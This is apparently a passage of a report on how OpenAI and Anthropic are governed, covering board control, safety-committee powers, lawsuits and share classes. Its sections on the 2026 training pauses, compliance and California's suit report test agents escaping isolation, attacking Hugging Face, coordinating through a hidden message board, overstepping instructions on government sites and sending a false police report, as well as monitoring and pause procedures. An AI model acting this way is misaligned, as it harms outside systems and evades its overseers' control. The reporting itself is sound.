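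Most of these powers are older than the agreements. OpenAI announced the committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member and only the power to make recommendations (OpenAI (2024)). In September 2024 Altman left, the committee gained the power to delay launches, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair (Fortune (2024)). Kolter has said that the agreements largely confirm authority the committee already had, according to Fortune (2025). Under the agreements, OpenAI can no longer take that authority away without telling the states. A written resolution of 15 September 2024 defines the authority's full scope, but it is not public.

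A majority of the company's directors must be independent, and only independent directors may sit on its audit, pay and nominating committees. An independent director cannot be an employee or manager, or have a relationship that could compromise the director's judgement. But the company's own board decides which relationships could do so. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties, which the company's chief compliance officer provides with outside lawyers.

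The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, rather than report only to stockholders every two years. Senior managers must be available to meet California's officials every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. The company must give the Foundation the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

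The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a material weakening of the Class N shares. The same applies to moving either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to review the change and charge the reasonable cost to the Foundation. The notice period gives the state three weeks to go to court before the change takes effect, but it does not give the state a veto.

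| Commitment | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- |
| The Foundation appoints and can remove directors, and must approve the six kinds of change | While it holds the Class N shares, which only its own board can decide to give up |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | No end date; the company's charter contains the rule |
| The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | No end date; California gets advance notice of any material change |
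| At least two Foundation directors stay off the company's board | Due within a year of the restructuring; no end date |
| Independent majority, annual public reports and meetings with officials | No end date |
| The California memorandum as a whole | Until OpenAI and the attorney general both agree in writing to end it |

Delaware's announcement gives no end date for its own terms. Nearly everything in the table lasts until someone, usually the Foundation's board, consents to change it. If the board agreed to give up the Class N shares, California could not forbid it under the memorandum and would have to persuade a court that the directors had breached their duty to the mission. A later attorney general who cared less about the matter could also agree to end the memorandum.

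### How OpenAI decides to release a model

The main internal policy for severe risks is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company last revised in April 2025. Together with the two agreements and the newer safety rules of November 2026, it produces roughly this sequence:

1. Staff test a model for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI may not deploy a model at the High threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical threshold, it needs such safeguards during development too, even if it never plans to release the model.
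2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, judges which thresholds the model has reached and whether the safeguards are good enough. It then makes a recommendation.
3. OpenAI's leadership, which means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, approves or rejects the recommendation.
4. The Safety and Security Committee reviews the decision. It can ask for more information, require further safeguards or halt the release.
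5. If the committee does not object, the company can release the model.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, adds an earlier checkpoint. It divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's own staff and public release, and requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The earlier review is useful because a model can do harm inside a company's network long before any customer uses it.

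The framework describes the committee as providing "oversight" of leadership's decisions, which could mean only that it reads about them afterwards. In practice it seems to do more. Kolter testified in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said that many other times, a model was held up because the committee requested information before its final review, and that nobody at the company had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign's assessment of OpenAI's first year under the agreements, treats this testimony as evidence that the committee's power to halt releases is real. The testimony is the best evidence available, since Kolter gave it under oath, but OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The lack of resistance might mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has not yet asked for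 anything that would be costly to the company.

The framework is also out of date. It refers to a single OpenAI board and omits the committee's power to halt a model that has passed the thresholds. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's AI safety law and the European Union's AI Act. It mostly covers externally deployed models, and covers internal ones only for certain risks. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking it. Not For Private Gain complains that it omits some of the stricter promises in the first framework, such as stopping further development of a model that reaches the Critical threshold. A company would naturally promise less where it can be fined for breaking a promise, but the omissions mean that the committee may be the only body able to hold managers to the stricter promises.

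### The committee's part in the 2026 training pauses

The release process was of little use in the summer of 2026, when the danger came from models that OpenAI had not released. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 7 August, it announced that a separate upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)).

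Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models the company meant to deploy. OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold until it restarted on 28 August. The company also described a new alarm procedure, in which its monitoring system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of flagging worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

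OpenAI began a second pause on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access, and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. The public learned of the pause around 25 September, when OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites over the summer. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

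On 28 September OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". She said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the concerns to the company's researchers and does not mention the committee.

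OpenAI did not mention the committee or the board in either of its August announcements. It did say that the committee would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. It has not said whether the committee knew about earlier escapes from test environments, asked for either pause or had to approve the restart. Kolter had made no public comment on the incidents by early September, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of them, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian technology site.

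The committee may have played a part despite this silence, since boards often press managers in private and let them make the announcement. If managers chose to pause, they can also choose to restart when a competitor gets ahead. The pauses offer more protection if the committee required them, because its members must consider only the mission when deciding when to resume.

It is also unclear how far the committee's power over training extends. The agreements give it oversight of model "development and deployment" and a general right to approve safety-related actions, but their example of the strongest measure it can take is halting a release, not a training run. It seems more natural to read them as letting the committee halt training too, because it would be odd for it to oversee development without being able to stop it. The contract between the Foundation and the company might settle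 the question, but it is not public.

The November rules add restrictions on training that do not depend on a board. Models are now trained without an internet connection, and a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have said what part the committee played in writing or approving these rules.

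Part-time directors cannot respond in 35 seconds, but they can decide how strict the rules should be, check whether staff follow them and refuse to let training restart until somebody has explained what went wrong. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The documentation would give directors something concrete to examine.

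Reading such documents critically takes time and expertise. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff dedicated to supporting the committee, though it has hired people to make grants. The company would have to supply such staff if the Foundation reasonably required them, so the Foundation would be partly responsible for any shortage. Taylor testified that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". This is a strange description of the body with the final say on safety, though he may have been speaking loosely in answer to a question about research staff. Outside evaluators now working inside OpenAI may help make up for any shortage of staff.

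### Nine directors on both boards

OpenAI's announcements up to September 2026 give the Foundation eleven directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board.

| Foundation director | Background | Seat on the company's board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bret Taylor | Software executive | Yes, as chair |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | Yes |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora; on the board in 2023 | Yes |
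| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | Yes |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired US Army general | Yes |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | Yes |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Yes |
| David Vélez | Head of the digital bank Nubank; joined July 2026 | Yes |
| Robin Vince | Head of the bank BNY; joined July 2026 | Yes |
| Zico Kolter | Computer scientist; chairs the Safety and Security Committee | Non-voting observer |
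| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher; joined September 2026 | Non-voting observer |

Critics object that the Foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors means little if the same people sit on both boards. A Foundation decision needs six of eleven votes, so even if Kolter and Christiano agree, they need four colleagues who also sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain argues that if the shared directors are mainly loyal to the company, the Foundation's control becomes "effectively meaningless". Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the Foundation's directors as people "who largely defer to Altman". The committee also includes shared directors. When Kolter took over as chair in 2024, the other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. If all three are still members, Christiano's arrival means that two of the committee's five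 members serve only on the Foundation's board.

Another concern is that two newer directors, Vélez and Vince, run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. A customer can still judge a product fairly, and a bank has good reason to want its supplier's AI to be secure. But a bank that has built its operations around OpenAI's models would suffer if the committee withdrew one, and the company's own board decides whether such ties compromise a director.

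OpenAI says it shares directors "to avoid fragmented governance" and to ensure that the mission and commercial success advance together. This argument has some weight, because the directors' ignorance of the business contributed to their defeat in November 2023. Shared directors see the budget and product plans and hear the chief executive's explanations at first hand. Two separate boards could also end up in a long fight, as Unilever and Ben & Jerry's did. Parent companies commonly put their own directors on a subsidiary's board for similar reasons.

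The argument about information is not enough to justify nine shared seats, because Kolter already has access to the company's meetings and papers without a vote there. The argument about conflict is better, but it depends on the idea that the two boards should rarely disagree. An ordinary parent company wants its subsidiary to make money, whereas the Foundation exists partly to stop its subsidiary when making money is dangerous.

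The conflict of duties is smaller on safety questions than critics sometimes suggest, because both boards must consider only the mission when deciding them. It is greater on other matters, where the same nine people can be on both sides. This can happen when the Foundation asks the company for staff, spends charitable money on something that also helps the company's reputation, or considers giving up some of its rights to make a share sale easier. A few directors who serve only the Foundation could help a lot in such cases, though they would need to be a majority to outvote the others.

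Under Delaware's wording, Christiano's appointment met the one-year deadline for a second Foundation director who doesn't serve on the company's board. California's version requires that at least one "current" director of the nonprofit, besides the committee's chair, serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" refers to the date of signing, a newcomer would not count. OpenAI had expected a second Foundation director to "transition" to serving only there, which suggests that somebody would leave the company's board. Instead the Foundation added a person, and the number of shared directors stayed at nine. It is still plausible that a newcomer counts, and Christiano probably brings more to the committee than a director who had moved off the company's board would have.

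Christiano led alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as people intend) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He also advises the American government's centre for AI standards, where, according to the OpenAI Foundation, he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, stressing that these were rough personal estimates. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He added that developers could slow down where necessary and that outsiders should judge them by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Few boards appoint a director who has just criticised the company in this way, and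 his appointment is a better sign of independence than any formal test, though he has one vote in eleven.

### What a stock market listing would leave in place

OpenAI is reportedly planning to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's right to appoint directors. As long as the Foundation kept its Class N stock, the company could offer public investors shares that carry no vote on appointments. Giving investors such a vote would require the Foundation's written approval, and California would get 21 days' notice of any change that removed the Foundation's sole right or materially weakened it. The memorandum has no clause that would terminate it if OpenAI listed its shares.

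A listed OpenAI would probably qualify as a controlled company, like Anthropic. But it would still be bound by its promises to the two states to keep a majority of independent directors and three fully independent committees, so the exemption from stock exchange rules would give it less freedom than it gives most controlled companies.

New shares would dilute the Foundation's stake, making a two-thirds vote against one of its directors somewhat easier to reach. With a 20% stake, for instance, the Foundation could lose if about 83% of the other votes went against it. That would still be difficult to reach when shares are widely held and many owners don't vote. More shareholders could also meet the threshold for suing over the balancing duty.

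An offering's effect on the committee is harder to predict. The committee's authority to halt a release comes from the Foundation's resolution and from the contract with the company, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the contractual rights would survive an offering. OpenAI must promptly give California any material amendment to the contract, and the Foundation must give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, so the company could not weaken that authority unnoticed. American companies generally have to file their material contracts when they list. If this one qualifies, investors and critics will also be able to read what the committee can stop.

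## The Musk lawsuit and the question of who can enforce OpenAI's mission

If OpenAI's directors let money influence a safety decision, they would break a promise to two states, but very few people could sue them for it. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission and lost in May 2026 because he had waited too long. In November, a group of nonprofits and the state of California each sued OpenAI under laws that apply to any business.

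### Why so few people can sue over a charity's mission

American courts generally don't let members of the public sue a charity for straying from its purpose, partly because charities would otherwise spend donations defending themselves against anyone with a grievance. Unlike a customer, who can sue a seller for not delivering a purchase, the people a charity exists to help have usually paid nothing. There may also be too many of them to name, as with OpenAI, whose beneficiaries are all of humanity.

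Donors usually can't sue either. Their money belongs to the charity once they give it, unless they attached a condition that a court will enforce. State laws make some exceptions. In California, for example, a charity's directors can sue over a breach of trust, and the attorney general can authorise a private person to sue on the state's behalf. Otherwise enforcement falls to the attorney general, who may lack the staff or the inclination.

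Everyone else can only ask the attorney general to act. Public Citizen's *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission* repeated the consumer group's earlier request that California investigate OpenAI's nonprofit status. Among other evidence, it cited Musk's claim that OpenAI had stopped publishing details of how it trained its models.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He first sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew the case that June and filed a new one in federal court in August. He argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, meaning a legal obligation to use the money for OpenAI's stated purpose. He said Altman and Brockman broke that trust by turning OpenAI into a business and enriching themselves.

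In March 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, declined to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on. The trial began in late April 2026, six months after the restructuring, which two attorneys general had accepted. The jury heard claims against OpenAI and its co-founders for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and a claim that Microsoft had aided the breach (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). Musk's antitrust claims were left for a possible second phase.

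Musk wanted the court to remove Altman from the board and end OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He also wanted $134 billion, according to The Decoder (2026), or $150 billion, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026).

Much of what the public knows about OpenAI's internal oversight comes from this trial, including the former directors' testimony about Altman's candour and Zico Kolter's testimony about the Safety and Security Committee. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter also confirmed that the nonprofit controlling OpenAI had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier. The nonprofit therefore had no full-time staff of its own for nearly five months after the restructuring.

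On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late (Michigan Public (2026)). They therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had breached a trust or whether Microsoft had helped. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it.

Musk had three years to sue, Fortune (2026) reported, so he could not rely on wrongs he knew about, or should have known about, before the summer of 2021. OpenAI had announced its capped-profit company in 2019. A donor who sued then would have had a weak case, because the nonprofit still had full control and a right to all profit above the caps. When a charity changes in small steps, a donor's lawsuit can easily go from too early to too late within a few years. But the deadline protects people who did nothing wrong, such as employees who joined and investors who put in money while the structure was public and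 unchallenged. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring a claim of this kind.

OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations had no conditions attached and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. They also accused him of "unclean hands", citing his attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival AI business. This defence lets a court refuse to help someone who has behaved unfairly in the same matter. After the verdict, OpenAI's lead lawyer, Bill Savitt, called the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor" (The American Bazaar). Before the trial, OpenAI had asked California's attorney general to investigate allegations that Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg were working together against it (Russell, *OpenAI asks AG to investigate Elon Musk's 'anti-competitive' behavior ahead of trial*).

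The charge about competition has some substance. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and in February 2025 he led a group that offered $97.4 billion to buy control of OpenAI from its nonprofit. If he had won everything he asked for in the lawsuit, OpenAI would have lost its chief executive and its main way of raising money. But Musk's stake in a competitor doesn't show that OpenAI kept its promises, and the jury did not reach the "unclean hands" defence. Very few donors could afford a three-week trial against OpenAI and Microsoft, and a donor with that much money and interest in AI may well own a competitor.

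Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to avoid "a precedent to loot charities". His lawyers were preparing the appeal in late May (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*). Gonzalez Rogers suggested the appeal would be difficult, since when the time limit for suing began to run is a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer (Fortune). Musk's fear about precedent seems exaggerated, because a verdict about dates does not determine what other charities may do with their assets.

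### Whether OpenAI has kept its promises to the states

California or Delaware would have to go to court to enforce a term of the 2025 agreements. California could treat its memorandum as a contract and ask a judge to make OpenAI comply. Delaware issued a statement of no objection, so its attorney general would probably rely more on her older powers over charities. Those powers let a state sue a charity's directors for neglecting its purpose and ask a court to remove them or recover misused assets.

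An attorney general first needs evidence that OpenAI has broken a term. The fullest public attempt to collect such evidence is Not For Private Gain's September 2026 assessment of 20 commitments. The coalition found OpenAI compliant with five and presumed it compliant with eight, mostly because nobody outside the company can check. It had doubts about the remaining seven.

| Commitment | Coalition's rating | Evidence |
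| --- | --- | --- |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Potentially noncompliant | OpenAI resumed cyberattack tests three days after its agents crashed an internal server |
| The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant | No known staff to support the Safety and Security Committee; no Foundation chief executive |
| A majority of the company's directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | Six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market |
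| OpenAI keeps reducing risks to teenagers and others | Partially compliant | New protections, which some experts and a state lawsuit call inadequate |
| Three company board committees have only independent directors | Uncertain | No public confirmation that the committees exist |
| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board | To be determined | Nobody named when the coalition wrote; Paul Christiano joined later |
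| The company publishes a yearly report on its mission | To be determined | First report due soon after the assessment |

The first rating is the most serious, and it rests mainly on the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another messages on an improvised board since 12 May. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required". About 700 agents later took part in the attack, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible. The system meant to monitor the models' reasoning had not been running on those tests.

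These facts are good evidence of careless testing but weaker evidence of a broken promise. The promise limits what directors may consider, but employees seem to have made most of the decisions that summer, and the directors may never have heard about them. To prove a breach, a state would need minutes or messages showing that directors weighed revenue against safety. The coalition's "potentially" is therefore fair, and so is its request that OpenAI disclose what it told the committee and when.

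It is also hard to sue over the directors' independence. Bret Taylor runs Sierra, a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. Altman has invested in several of OpenAI's partners and suppliers. But Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI. The board itself judges the other directors' outside ties, so OpenAI could have six directors with such ties and still meet the independence requirement.

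The coalition also criticises how slowly the Foundation gives money away. In March it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, less than 1% of its nearly $200 billion stake. A private foundation would legally have to distribute about 5%. The Foundation's excuse is reasonable, since most of its wealth is stock in an unlisted company and is hard to sell quickly. It may also be paying for things the company would otherwise have bought, which would be harder to excuse. The Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, while Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appear to have contributed from their businesses.

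### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack by early September, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). On 16 November he sued both the OpenAI Foundation and the company. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a legal claim against conduct that harms a right the whole public shares, and neither depends on OpenAI's origin as a charity.

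Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, but removed safeguards during testing and missed signs that agents had escaped. He writes that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

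Bonta's case under the unfair competition law is easier to prove than one about the mission, because he has to show only that OpenAI misled people or endangered the public, not what any director was thinking. The law also allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and a judge decides what counts as a violation. If each of a million misled users counted as one, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. By comparison, California's AI safety law caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Any penalty the Foundation paid would come out of the charitable assets that Bonta, as attorney general, is supposed to protect.

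The suit also raises doubts about how much the state learns from its quarterly meetings with OpenAI's managers. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will continue to share information. If Bonta is right, the state did not learn enough from a year of meetings to understand the two-and-a-half-day attack.

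States that never signed an agreement with OpenAI have acted too. Fifteen of them demanded an explanation of the attack in August (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

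### A suit to stop frontier development

Four days before California sued, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed a much broader case in the same San Francisco court. They want a judge to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). One of their lawyers, Tyler Whitmer, also signed the September assessment.

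They rely on the same unfair competition law as Bonta, which covers practices that are unlawful, unfair or deceptive. Private plaintiffs can use it only if they lost money or property because of the practice. An advocacy group can sometimes meet this test by showing that it diverted staff time to deal with the practice. If the group wins, a court can order the defendant to stop and to return what it took from victims, but cannot award damages.

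Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists some of the practices the plaintiffs call unlawful, including building artificial general intelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. Much of the evidence in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) is the companies' own warnings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Anthropic also told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

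The plaintiffs will probably struggle to get the order they want. No American statute forbids building artificial general intelligence, and California judges sometimes decline unfair competition cases that would require them to set economic policy. A judge could well decide that halting an industry is a job for Congress. The plaintiffs can answer that Congress has not done so and that the harm has begun, since AI agents have broken into other organisations' systems and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. A narrower order, such as a ban on testing cyberattack models with open access to the internet, would be much easier to justify.

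The case could also discourage candour. If executives' warnings become evidence against them, their lawyers will advise them to stop giving warnings, and the public will know less. But it would be strange if a company that announced its product might kill everyone faced less legal risk than one that had kept quiet.

### The four routes compared

Shareholders with enough stock can also sue to enforce the directors' balancing duty. The Foundation has enough stock, but it would hardly need to sue because it can replace the directors.

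| Route | Who may sue | What they must show | What a court can order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State | An attorney general | A broken agreement, neglect of the charitable mission, an unfair practice or a public nuisance | Compliance, removal of a charity's directors, new safeguards, penalties, surrender of profits |
| Donor | Someone whose gift carried an enforceable condition | That OpenAI broke the condition, in a suit filed before the deadline | Return of assets to the charity, possibly changes to its structure or leadership |
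| Shareholder | For the balancing duty, holders of at least 2% of the shares, or less after a listing | That directors were uninformed, had a conflict or made a choice no sensible person would approve | Usually an order to the board; rarely damages |
| Consumer group | A group that lost money or property because of the practice | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive practice | An end to the practice and repayment of victims, but no damages |

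Suppose OpenAI restarted a dangerous training run early because a delay would hurt its stock market listing. Microsoft has enough shares to sue but would probably profit from the restart. Musk would have to connect the decision to a condition on money he gave years earlier. A consumer group might not hear of the restart until something went wrong, and would then have to prove its own loss. An attorney general could issue subpoenas before filing a case. Of the four, only the attorney general could sue over the mission itself without owning stock or having donated, but would still need a reason to investigate and enough staff to continue if OpenAI resisted.

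## Anthropic: a trust that elects most directors and founders who hold most votes

Anthropic began as a business, so no attorney general supervises its mission the way California's and Delaware's supervise OpenAI's. As a substitute, its founders created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members elect a majority of the company's directors. The trust has up to five members, all outsiders with no financial stake in Anthropic. Since the company listed its shares in November 2026, its seven co-founders have held a narrow majority of the votes on almost everything else shareholders decide. The other shareholders own about nine tenths of the company but cannot outvote the trust or the founders.

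### The design of the trust

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its investment documents in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so the company used the time to rework the legal structure with outside lawyers, who also looked for weaknesses in it. At the close of a funding round in 2023, Anthropic amended its charter to create a special class of stock, Class T, and issued it to the trust.

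Anthropic expected AI to affect the public unusually strongly, and reasoned that the public, unlike customers, workers and suppliers, can't bargain with a company over the harm it does them. The public benefit corporation form lets directors weigh AI's effects on the public. But only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so directors still have more reason to please stockholders than anyone else. Anthropic's solution was to create "a different kind of stockholder", one that gains nothing when the share price rises.

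The trust is legally a purpose trust, which exists to pursue an aim instead of benefiting named people. Its aim is the same as Anthropic's, and trustees must use their powers to make the company balance stockholders' interests against those of the people it affects. The company can enforce the trust's terms in court, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough equity for long enough. Users and other members of the public can't sue the trustees for neglecting their interests, even though the trust is meant to protect them.

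Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND Corporation; Kanika Bahl, who ran the global health charity Evidence Action; Neil Buddy Shah, who ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Zach Robinson, who ran the American arm of the charity Effective Ventures; and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so the other trustees, not management, decide whether to renew a trustee's term.

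The membership has changed almost completely since then. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees and one empty seat. Shah still chairs the trust. The others are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October. The legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined in the interim, with Anthropic citing his background in law and international affairs, but he is no longer a trustee.

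Trustees hold no equity, as Anthropic (2026) repeated when it announced Bernanke's appointment in July. The 2023 announcement doesn't mention a fee for their work. A fixed fee would give trustees no reason to want a higher share price, but a large one could make them reluctant to upset the colleagues who vote on their next term.

### From one director to four of seven

The trust's power grew in stages. In the original design, which Morley and colleagues helped draft, the trust elected one of five directors, then two, then three. Each step depended on how much time had passed or how much money Anthropic had raised, and the trust was to have a majority within four years. Anthropic argued that a young company works best with few people to consult and needs more checks as it affects more people. The delay also let the company correct mistakes before the trust had much power.

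By 2026 the board had seven seats, of which the trust filled four. In April the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors were now a majority of the board. The majority lasted only until May, when another trust-appointed director, Jay Kreps, resigned. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's charter, reports that the trust had not replaced him by early October.

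| Director | Who elected them, before the listing |
| --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | Common shareholders |
| Daniela Amodei, president and chair of the board | Common shareholders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Investors holding preferred shares |
| Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | The trust |
| Chris Liddell, a former White House official | The trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | The trust |
| Empty since May 2026 | The trust |

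With six directors in place, the board could split three to three. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, provided that he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. If the trust's three directors had wanted to delay a model and the other three had not, Dario Amodei's side would have won, even though the trust had the right to a majority. In its October filing, Anthropic describes the trust's directors as a majority of the "authorized" members of the board, which includes empty seats. The trustees still had the power to restore their majority at any time by agreeing on a candidate, but they did not do so for about five months, while the company prepared for the largest stock offering in history.

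### Five classes of shares

In August 2026, the press reported a plan to give the founders more votes. By September, the company was asking its shareholders to approve it, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The October filing describes the result.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
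| A | Public investors, co-founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total together | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the total on general matters, including directors whom the trust does not elect | None |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
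| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |

The founders' 50.1% of the vote and the trust's majority of board seats are powers over different things, so they can't meaningfully be added together, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Issuing more Class A shares doesn't dilute the founders' voting percentage. If a business partner sells its Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they convert to Class A shares, but the new votes come out of the 49.9% the founders don't hold.

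The co-founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each. Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares into a fund for public benefit, and Lichtenberg puts these at about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 16.9 billion shares. On that count, each founder owns about 1.4% of Anthropic, and the seven together own about 10%. (Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed an earlier estimate that Dario Amodei owned about 2%.) The founders' Class A shares add at least five percentage points to the 50.1% of the vote, so they start with about 55%.

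The founders' ownership stake will fall as they give shares away, but their 50.1% of the votes won't. Each founder can give away 98% of their shares, well beyond the 80% they have pledged, and keep a say over the Class F share. If all seven did that, they would own about 0.2% of the company and still cast 50.1% of the votes. The donations may not create many independent voters either. The public benefit fund's Class N shares carry no votes, and the exhibits to the filing include two irrevocable proxies that give Dario Amodei the votes of charitable shareholders, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Founders who give away most of their wealth have less to gain from a rising share price, which is a point in favour of letting them keep control. But they also have little to lose if the company does badly, which may worry outside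 shareholders.

### An ordinary shareholder proposal

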